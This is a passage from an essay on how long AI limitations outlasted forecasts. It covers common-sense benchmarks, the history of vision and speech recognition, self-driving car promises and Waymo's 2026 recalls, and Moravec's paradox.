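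Those problems came from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), which was partly a test of whether the new scores reflected common sense. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and an algorithm removed those that a simple classifier could solve from statistical patterns in the wording. On the harder set that remained, people scored 94 per cent and the best model scored 79, or 59 when trained on only a small number of examples. In 2022 a Google model trained on WinoGrande problems scored 96 per cent.

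### Did the scores show common sense?

Critics thought the test was easier to cheat than it looked. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2019), by Trichelair and colleagues, describes a question in which a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. People remove trees and repair roofs, so a program can answer correctly just by associating two words. Trichelair and colleagues found this weakness in about one in seven of the standard questions.

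The more damaging criticism, in *Back to Square One* (2021), concerned the scoring. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly, which seems fair, since the pairs were the whole reason for trusting the test. Under that rule, popular language models without special training on pronoun problems did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the progress came from the special training, which could not plausibly cover everything people know about the world.

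That was a good argument about the models of 2021, but it didn't show that Lenat was right to think a program needs a handwritten foundation before it can learn much from text. He still held a version of this view in July 2023, a month before his death. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) wanted to combine language models with explicit knowledge, so that people could check every step of an argument and the source of each fact. They admitted that inference is far too slow in a logic expressive enough for anything people can say in English, and that Cyc had needed special methods to get around this.

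Their evidence against language models on their own included failures of common sense by ChatGPT. It wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also wrongly answered a question about whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they were not round. These failures are real, but a handful of examples can't establish how often a model fails or whether it would fail again on a second try.

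### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper by researchers at Google, measured this directly with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. At least one of five strong models from earlier in the year had failed each original, and at least three out of four people had solved it without tools.

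On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, they averaged 86 per cent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8 to 92.4 per cent.

The consistency score falls quickly because one wrong answer can lower it sharply for a whole family of questions. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be correct. Suppose a model gets three questions in a family right every time and the fourth right on five runs out of six. Its single-try score for the family is 23 out of 24, or 96 per cent. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs from six leave out the run with the wrong answer, so its consistency score is 33 per cent.

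A low consistency score doesn't mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four close variants, it usually failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its close variants. Someone who understood the task and occasionally slipped would produce much the same pattern. The slips are not pure chance, however, because different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

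Most of the errors also have little to do with common sense as McCarthy meant it. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions and directions, and miscounted objects. A model that miscounts mugs may still have good knowledge of mugs and steam. Only 16 of the 544 questions are classed as common sense and physical reasoning. They belong to a wider group of 18 families on reasoning and language, where the best consistency score was 89 per cent, equivalent to failing two families. With so few families, that score could easily be off by ten points.

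In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors look like recall of a known text, which supports the older criticism of Winograd scores. People make such errors too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

### Two scores and two verdicts

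By the single-try score, the limitation is gone. The five best models scored higher on the full set than people did on the original questions, where people got 90.8 per cent. This was despite a selection that favoured people, since the researchers had removed originals that too many people got wrong and kept only ones that a model had got wrong.

There is no human consistency score for comparison, because each person tried an original only once. If people's mistakes fell at random, they would get all four related questions right about 68 per cent of the time. If the same few people made all the mistakes, the figure would be closer to 91 per cent. So people might not beat the models' 86 per cent. But someone who wants to hand over a task completely needs to know how often the system will fail, even if people might fail as often. An error rate of 2 per cent hardly matters to a person who asks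 one question and can judge the answer, but it means about twenty mistakes a day in a process that makes a thousand decisions a day with nobody checking. The exam's questions are harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be, so the error rate in practice may well be lower.

The single-try score is thus evidence about the test stage, and the consistency score is evidence about ordinary use. For the test stage, the earliest possible end date is 2019, but the evidence for it is weak because RoBERTa had trained on thousands of problems of the same kind. GPT-2, which had not, scored well below people. The limitation had ended by 2026 at the latest, when general-purpose models outscored people on new questions chosen to be hard for machines. These dates give an overrun ratio of 6 to 7.4 for Lenat's 1989 forecast, which allowed about five years, or 3.5 to 4.2 when measured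 from 1984, when he originally allowed ten. The second range is probably fairer, since his 1989 forecast repeated the old deadline.

Computers still lack enough common sense for ordinary use without anyone checking their answers, so the full duration of this limitation is not yet known. On text-only questions, the nine best models had consistency scores between 83 and 97 per cent. The top of that range may already be good enough for a lot of office work, but not for jobs where a single absurd answer could hurt someone.

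## Speech and image recognition, which waited for data and computing power

Most mistakes the strongest models still make on easy questions come from misreading pictures. Programmers have worked on this problem since at least 1966, when MIT's AI group began its Summer Vision Project. The project has become a standard example of overconfidence. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) describes it as a plan to solve most open problems in computer vision in one summer. *50 years of computer vision*, a message sent to a university mailing list in 2016, says MIT gave object recognition to undergraduates as a summer job.

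### What MIT planned for the summer of 1966

The original plan was more modest. Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, wanted summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". In July the program was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a single colour or texture on each face and a plain background. In August the group would try busier surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then tools and cups.

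Papert was therefore scheduling a demonstration in an internal work plan, not predicting that anyone would solve vision by September. Treating the memo as a dated claim would give an absurd overrun ratio of nearly 300, because the deadline was two months away and programs first beat a person on a standard recognition test in 2015, 49 years later. The plan still seems to have been optimistic, since vision remained a major part of the laboratory's work in Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969).

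The memo also describes how the program would work:

1. Measure the light at each point through colour filters, and calculate colour and texture.
2. Group neighbouring points with nearly constant values into regions.
3. Trace the outline of each region and divide it into straight, convex and concave pieces.
4. Compare the result with handwritten descriptions. A cylinder, for example, has one face with a smooth convex outline and another bounded by a line, a convex curve, a line and a concave curve, with opposite pieces parallel.

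This could work for a plain cylinder on a plain table. But a shadow or a printed label breaks one face into several regions, a cup's handle complicates the outline, and a hand around the cup hides part of it. A programmer can write a rule for each complication, but real scenes combine them in too many ways to write rules for.

### Pierce's case against speech recognition

John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, thought that speech researchers were wasting their time. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he argued that people don't hear every word distinctly, but guess the rest from a general sense of what the conversation is about. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine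 could not type out general speech without "an intelligence and a knowledge of language" like a native speaker's. His argument was close to Bar-Hillel's about translation and, according to Furui, led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for several years.

A draft reply from that year survives among John McCarthy's computer files in SAILDART (1969), an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. It concedes that transcribing speech often requires understanding it, but says nobody yet knew how much a program could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone. It adds that a program that takes commands needs to consider only those that make sense at the time. The best system could recognise 100 words with 95 per cent accuracy, which the draft calls "not good enough". It suggests that voice control might become worth paying for with computers ten times as powerful and a few more years of work.

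Pierce was right that sound alone is too ambiguous, but the systems that came close to human transcribers in 2016 and 2017 had nothing like a native speaker's intelligence. They got much of the missing context from statistics about which words tend to follow which.

### Bill Gates's forecasts

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was much more hopeful than Pierce. He made one forecast in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, which Elon University excerpts in a database of predictions. Tech Monitor reported another from a 1998 conference, and ADTmag's *Free enough hardware?* (2004) quoted one from an interview. Two more are in transcripts of his speeches, *Remarks by Bill Gates* (2001) and *College Tour* (2008).

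| Year | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Computers will be able to decipher an arbitrary spoken sentence | 2005 | Missed |
| 1998 | Every personal computer will see, listen and learn | 2008 | Missed |
| 2001 | Speech and handwriting will be moving into the mainstream | 2006 to 2011 | Roughly right for speech on phones and in cars |
| 2004 | Speech in every device will be a solved problem | 2014 | Missed, probably by a few years |
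| 2008 | People will do more searches by speech than by keyboard | 2013 | Missed |

Gates also predicted in 1997 that speech would "soon" be the main way to control a PC (Forbes, 1997, *Speak Now, or Hold Your PC*), but that forecast had no specific deadline.

The early forecasts failed because speech recognition was not good enough. Price (1998) wrote in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* that systems worked reasonably well for careful speakers in quiet places, but that even minor noise could make them much worse. By 2008 Ford was selling cars that responded to spoken commands, and Gates admitted that computer scientists had missed their date by "a couple of decades or so". The 2004 forecast came closer, since many phones had voice assistants by 2014, though in March of that year Google's Larry Page conceded that speech recognition was "not very good", according to a timeline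 by speech researcher Roger Moore in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*.

The 2008 forecast depended as much on people's habits as on the accuracy of speech recognition. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) pointed out that typing lets people work without disturbing their colleagues or telling everyone what they are doing. This objection still applied in 2016. Moore's timeline lists a study from that year that found speech recognition beating people's typing, but also a survey in which only 3 per cent of iPhone owners felt comfortable using Apple's voice assistant in public. Gates said in his 2008 speech that the keyboard would not go away, although CBS News' *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards* gave the opposite impression.

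### From handmade features to learned ones

Programs that read printed text switched early from hand-built methods to learning from examples. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the switch in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). Good reading programs appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 million instructions per second (10 MIPS). They relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. By then the programs had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than "overburdened programmers" could.

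Speech systems had also begun to learn. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated Sphinx II, which could handle several thousand words from any English speaker. The group trained its word detectors on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. But engineers still chose which measurements of the sound the program received, and assumed a simple statistical model of how sounds follow one another. More recordings could improve the numbers in the model but could not correct its assumptions. Moore notes that the consensus at a major speech conference in 2003 was that existing methods were "running out of steam".

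Deep neural networks learn much more from examples and rely less on hand-written rules. A network passes a picture through many layers of simple calculations to guess what it shows. It learns in the same way as a translation network, but from correct labels instead of human translations. Over many examples, the early layers learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of them. Nobody has to write a rule that ignores the writing on a cigarette packet, because the training pictures show packets with different writing under the same label. The same procedure works on sound.

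ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures, made the effect easy to see. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and its answer counted as wrong only if all five missed. The winners' error rates below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), except the 2011 rate, which comes from *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016).

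| Year | Winner's error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. In early 2015 another network achieved an error rate of 4.94 per cent. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) described this as the first published result better than the human error rate of 5.1 per cent.

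That human figure came from one person who had practised on the categories. A second person got 12.0 per cent wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Many human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as the 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. A program that has memorised all the labels has an advantage here that has little to do with seeing. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* does not claim that machines had become better than people at recognising objects in general. So 2015 is a reasonable date for the test stage for naming the object in a photograph, but not for vision as a whole.

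### How good are people at transcribing a phone call?

The best-known speech recognition test was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers often paired it with CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

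In January 2016 Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, said that speech recognition would match people within three years. In October the company announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that its system had done so. IBM doubted the figures for human performance and took its own measurements, which Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*.

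| | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professional transcribers, Microsoft's measurement | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best transcriber, IBM's measurement | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft measured professionals doing their normal work, with one person transcribing and another correcting. IBM's transcribers listened to each recording three or four times before a senior colleague checked the result. Both are fair measures of human performance, but Microsoft's matters more to a company deciding whether to replace its transcribers, while IBM's is closer to what people can do when they try hard.

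IBM's paper also shows that the Switchboard test was flawed, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the test set also appeared in the training recordings. CallHome was a fairer test, and on it IBM's system made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber. Saon and colleagues called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream". The earliest defensible date for the test stage is therefore 2016, for phone calls between strangers, though a stricter reader would choose a later date. That is 21 years after Gates's ten-year forecast about arbitrary sentences, an overrun ratio of 2.1.

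### Was computing power the missing part?

Moravec thought that the slowness of computers explained most of the delay, and he calculated how much power perception needs. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes roughly ten images a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each comparable detection:

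1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 100 million MIPS. This second step is much less reliable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that his estimate for the brain had been 1 million MIPS in the 1970s and 10 million in the 1980s. The last tenfold increase came from comparing the volumes of the brain and retina instead of their numbers of neurons.

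The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, a thousandth of what Moravec thought was needed to match the retina alone. But his adviser, McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec's own figures partly support McCarthy. The Summer Vision Project used still scenes, so its program did not have to work as fast as an eye. At 1 MIPS, finding the edges in a million-point picture would take only 100 seconds, so slow hardware alone can't explain why a program given all night could not recognise a cup. Learning takes far more computation. At the same speed, finding the edges in 1.2 million such pictures once would take nearly four years, and a network has to go through its training pictures many times. IBM's speech networks of 2017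 each took about two weeks to train on a single graphics processor. By a rough calculation, the same training would have taken centuries on a 100-MIPS workstation from the mid-1990s.

Still, computing power was not enough by itself. Moravec wrote, in a passage quoted by Grace (2015), that a home computer had about 10,000 MIPS by 2009. That was ten times his figure for the retina, yet the ImageNet winner a year later failed on more than a quarter of the pictures. This doesn't refute his estimate for the brain, because the retina does only the first stage of seeing, but nobody could have used the retina figure to predict when object recognition would arrive.

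The fall in errors between 2011 and 2012 is better evidence that the method mattered. Contestants had the same training pictures in both years and could buy similar hardware, but AlexNet cut the error rate by more than a third. Networks with the same general design had read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, but they were trained without ImageNet or graphics processors.

IBM's experiments isolate the effect of more data. The same network had an error rate of 11.4 per cent on Switchboard after training on 300 hours of speech and 9.2 per cent after training on about 2,000. The kind of data mattered too. Only 15 of the roughly 2,000 hours came from CallHome, a collection of calls between relatives, which helps explain why the system did so much worse on those calls.

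These cases support the more general argument that a limitation disappears once there is a learning method that keeps improving with scale, and enough data and computation for the task. The argument is weak if nobody says in advance how much is enough, because any delay is then consistent with it. One can always say that a task computers still do badly needs more data or computation. Moravec deserves credit for publishing numbers that could turn out wrong.

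### Accents, noise and less-recorded languages

By 2026, speech recognition was in everyday use for many purposes, and people could dictate messages and give commands in major languages without an expert present. Good scores on the Switchboard test don't guarantee good results with a strong accent or in a noisy room, because the test covers mostly familiar voices speaking American English on the telephone.

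Human performance is also harder to define for accented and non-native speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that researchers have used an error rate of about 5.8 per cent as a human benchmark, but that such speech may be harder for human transcribers too. The only correct transcript of a conversation is the one people produce. An error rate of 10 per cent on heavily accented speech could be better or worse than a person's, depending on who transcribed it and how often they listened.

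Speech recognition is probably still weakest for languages with few recordings. IBM's network lost accuracy when its training data was cut to 300 hours, and many languages have far less transcribed speech than that. Systems trained on many languages at once can transfer some of what they learn between languages, which should narrow the gap. But the Switchboard and CallHome results don't show that it has closed, so the limitation is best treated as a censored case for these languages.

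## Self-driving cars, household robots and the rare cases that demonstrations leave out

A car has to be right almost every time before it can do without a driver, because running a red light can't be corrected afterwards the way a misheard word in dictation can. Engineers built vehicles that steered themselves along motorways in the 1980s, but the public could not book a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

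### From an empty motorway to a mock town

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, sent out a Mercedes van that steered itself at up to 96 km/h along 20 kilometres of motorway not yet open to traffic. Its computers were far too slow to analyse whole pictures many times a second, so the program used engineers' knowledge of roads to keep a mathematical model of the lane and the van's movement. It predicted where the lane's edges would appear in the next picture, searched only small windows around those spots, and corrected the model if the edges were elsewhere.

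This worked well on motorways, which have painted edges and gentle curves. In 1995 one of Dickmanns's later cars travelled from Munich to Denmark in normal traffic and drove itself for about 95 per cent of the distance. Its longest stretch without help was 158 kilometres. But someone still had to sit in the driver's seat and watch the road throughout, because nobody knew when the car would need help.

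In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised races to speed up development. In the first, in March 2004, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert course before it got stuck. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, used lasers to find smooth ground close by, then looked for similar colours further ahead in its camera image, so it kept learning what the road looked like as it drove.

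The desert had no oncoming traffic, and DARPA gave each team a list of GPS points along the route shortly before the start. A third race, in 2007, was held on the streets of a disused air base. Vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars, and six finished, but the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. All three races were demonstrations in which the organisers decided what the vehicles would encounter. The military missed its 2015 deadline.

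### The promised dates

Google hired several engineers from the races and started its own project in 2009. On 25 September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience one. Carmakers and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, soon gave their own dates.

| Year | Who | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
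| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Brin | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | About three years late |
| 2013 | Nissan | Commercially viable self-driving cars | 2020 | Missed |
| 2015 | Musk | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | BMW | Fully automated driving in series production | 2021 | Missed |
| 2016 | Ford | Driverless cars in high volume for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed, and Ford closed its developer in 2022 |
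| 2017 | General Motors | Large-scale robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Missed |
| 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |

Brin came closest. From April 2017 Waymo, as Google's project was by then called, gave selected families near Phoenix rides with an employee in the driver's seat. If that counts as experiencing a self-driving car, Brin was right. Waymo opened rides without an employee to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, which gives an overrun ratio of 1.6. It opened the service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, which gives a ratio of about 2.4. These ratios are low compared with those for translation, partly because Brin made his prediction 25 years after Dickmanns had solved the easy part of the problem with his van.

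General Motors eventually opened a service through its subsidiary Cruise. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner and scores his own forecasts every year, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. GM suspended the service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit, and shut it down a year later.

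Musk promised cars that customers would own and could use anywhere, which is harder than running a taxi service. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that in the summer of 2026, more than ten years after Musk's two-year forecast, even Tesla's taxis still had a human driver inside or following in another car. The ratio of actual to predicted time for the 2015 forecast is therefore at least 5.

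Tesla hopes to make its driver-assistance system driverless by improving it step by step. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls this approach a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, but the history since 1995 supports the point. An assistance system can improve for years while the driver handles whatever it can't, but a driverless car has to handle those situations itself.

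### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Even a perfect car would have needed a long time to prove itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, worked out how long. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about

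e^(−*rn*)

To be 95 per cent confident that a car is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs a run without a death so long that a car with the human death rate would manage it only 5 per cent of the time. That means e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* is about 3 and

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

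The test is also easy to fail. It is designed so that a car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a car twice as safe has only a 22 per cent chance. A single death during the test raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. If the tester changes the software partway through, they also have to decide whether the earlier miles still count, since a slightly different version drove them.

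A prototype that covers 10,000 miles without a death in a demonstration gives almost no evidence about fatal crashes, because an average human driver has a 99.99 per cent chance of doing the same. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do long before it can show that they kill fewer. At the rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the lower injury rate.

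### Why nobody can list the rare cases

A car also has to cope with situations its engineers never thought of. Suppose there are a million kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. The car will then meet an odd situation about every 100 miles. After 10 million miles of testing, the engineers will have seen about 95,000 kinds and missed the other 905,000, so the car will still meet a new kind about every 110 miles. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever most odd situations are each too rare to show up in testing.

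The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a car doesn't need a separate rule for every oddity. A mattress and a sofa in the road call for much the same response, and a system that learns from examples may handle the sofa after seeing only mattresses. It is hard to know how far that learning carries over until many of the cars are on the road.

Waymo's robotaxis could not reliably handle freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs and into the zones. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 and reported more than a dozen such incidents to the federal regulator in June, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It gradually resumed the rides from the end of July.

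On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo said there was no collision or injury on Route 101, and it stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

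Two recalls followed, each a formal notice of a safety defect. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. The freeway recall listed 11 such entries and still had no final fix on 28 November, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Road works are not rare, but each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and trucks. Waymo had known about this weakness for six months without fixing it.

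Waymo has now had to take its cars off freeways, the first roads on which cars drove themselves, probably because of the speed. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a situation can usually slow down, stop and request help. On a freeway, stopping is itself dangerous, and at 65 miles an hour the car has much less time to recognize that a lane is closed.

### Waymo's figures for the autumn of 2026

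Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, although Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13. The fleet grew by about 16 per cent between the June and November recalls, from the 3,871 vehicles reported in TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. The most detailed figures come from California's regulator, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, compares them for the latest two quarters. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in Hubbard's article.

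| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no passenger | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | About 10 | 6.0 |
| Stops for remote help per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |

In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, its highest figure so far. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that more than half of the fleet is in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, so California probably accounts for more than half of all rides.

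The rate of six collisions per million miles can't fairly be compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers, about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, because California counts every contact, however slight, while human drivers seldom report a scraped bumper. Potter cites Waymo's own comparison, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer serious ones.

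The injury figure can at least be tested. Over 33.3 million miles, average American driving would produce about 26 reported injuries, so one quarter's driving in one state would be enough to show a reduction of four-fifths. The same driving would produce only 0.36 deaths, which is too few for a comparison. But at its present pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in California alone in just over two years. The problem that Kalra and Paddock described, which is severe for a company with a hundred test cars, is fairly mild for one that already has thousands of taxis. However, Waymo chose the comparison itself, and it drove nearly half of its recent California miles without a passenger who could have been hurt.

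Waymo's competitors are much smaller. In October Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles to its service within a week, an area about the size of Tesla's entire Houston service area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Amazon's Zoox expanded in San Francisco in 2026, but that summer Brooks still considered it "not really available to the public".

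### The people who help the cars

Brooks does not accept that Waymo has delivered what the industry promised. He counts three groups of people who support its driverless cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look through the cameras and tell a car, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers, often paid about $20, go out to a stuck car to do things such as close a door that a passenger left open.

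Californian cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 1,760 times a day, four times per hundred rides, and once every 206 miles. Hubbard notes that the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the number of stops grew in proportion to the miles driven. Brooks expects this rate to decide whether robotaxis ever make money. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Those figures are weak evidence of what remote help costs, because they include other businesses and because a fast-growing company spends heavily before it earns.

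Remote help works well as long as cars need it at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that a queue built up. Cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Brooks worries about what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the helpers would have their own families to look after. Waymo responded to the problem by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively, which should reduce the queues but also removes a human check.

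The case against Brooks is that the public now rides in cars without a driver. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could download the app and order a car. Waymo had made the same offer in Dallas in August, after carrying nearly 150,000 people there from a waiting list. In California, the cars drive the equivalent of about 96 of every 100 rides without stopping for help. A person who answers an occasional question for many cars isn't driving them, just as an air traffic controller isn't flying the planes.

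Brooks says "self driving" originally meant a car with no driver on board and no remote driver "offering control inputs". Waymo's cars nearly meet even that definition, because they steer and brake themselves while staff give advice. His better argument is that people once imagined a family car that would take its owner anywhere, whereas Waymo runs a fleet of taxis in chosen areas that currently don't use freeways.

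The right verdict therefore depends on the forecast. Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars, and they do. By that standard, the need for a driver ended in 2020, at first in one suburban area. Musk's claim of complete autonomy is still unmet. Ordinary use is also a censored case, because experts are still involved, though they now work from an office instead of the driver's seat.

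### Moravec's paradox

A taxi company can keep its cars off difficult streets, but a household robot has to work in whatever home its buyer has, and it has to touch things. Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

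Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at these things that they don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so human brains are poorly adapted to it and people find it hard. Computers have no such history, so how easy a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much calculation it takes.

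In 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, while Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. Despite this striking contrast, the paradox is weaker as a general law, because it draws attention to tasks where people and machines differ most and leaves out the many that are easy for both or hard for both. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect eyesight, yet programs with enough labelled pictures matched people at naming objects in photographs well before programs could do research mathematics. The amount of suitable training data seems to explain more of the delay than the age of the skill does.

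### Touch and clutter

To pick up a cup, a person has to grip it hard enough that it doesn't slip and gently enough that it doesn't break. The right force depends on the cup's weight and whether it is wet. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors that detect pressure, vibration and the first signs of slipping. The Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson filmed a volunteer taking a match from a box and lighting it, then numbed the volunteer's fingertips and filmed the same task. The volunteer fumbled and took several times as long, despite being able to see as well as before.

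Small errors also cause more trouble for a robot hand than for a car. A car can drive normally five centimetres off the middle of its lane, but a robot finger half a centimetre off may miss a cup's handle or knock the cup over, and then things are no longer where the robot predicted. Cloth is even harder to handle because it has no fixed shape. When a robot picks up a shirt by the sleeve, it can't predict from the shirt's position alone what the rest of it will do.

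Objects in clutter hide and support one another. Someone looking for keys at the bottom of a bag pushes other things aside and finds them by feel. Brooks notes that people can also hold and move several small objects in one hand at once, and that humanoid robot makers have shown no videos of their machines doing either. Their robots mostly pinch objects between two surfaces, and do it very slowly.

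### Why training data are scarce

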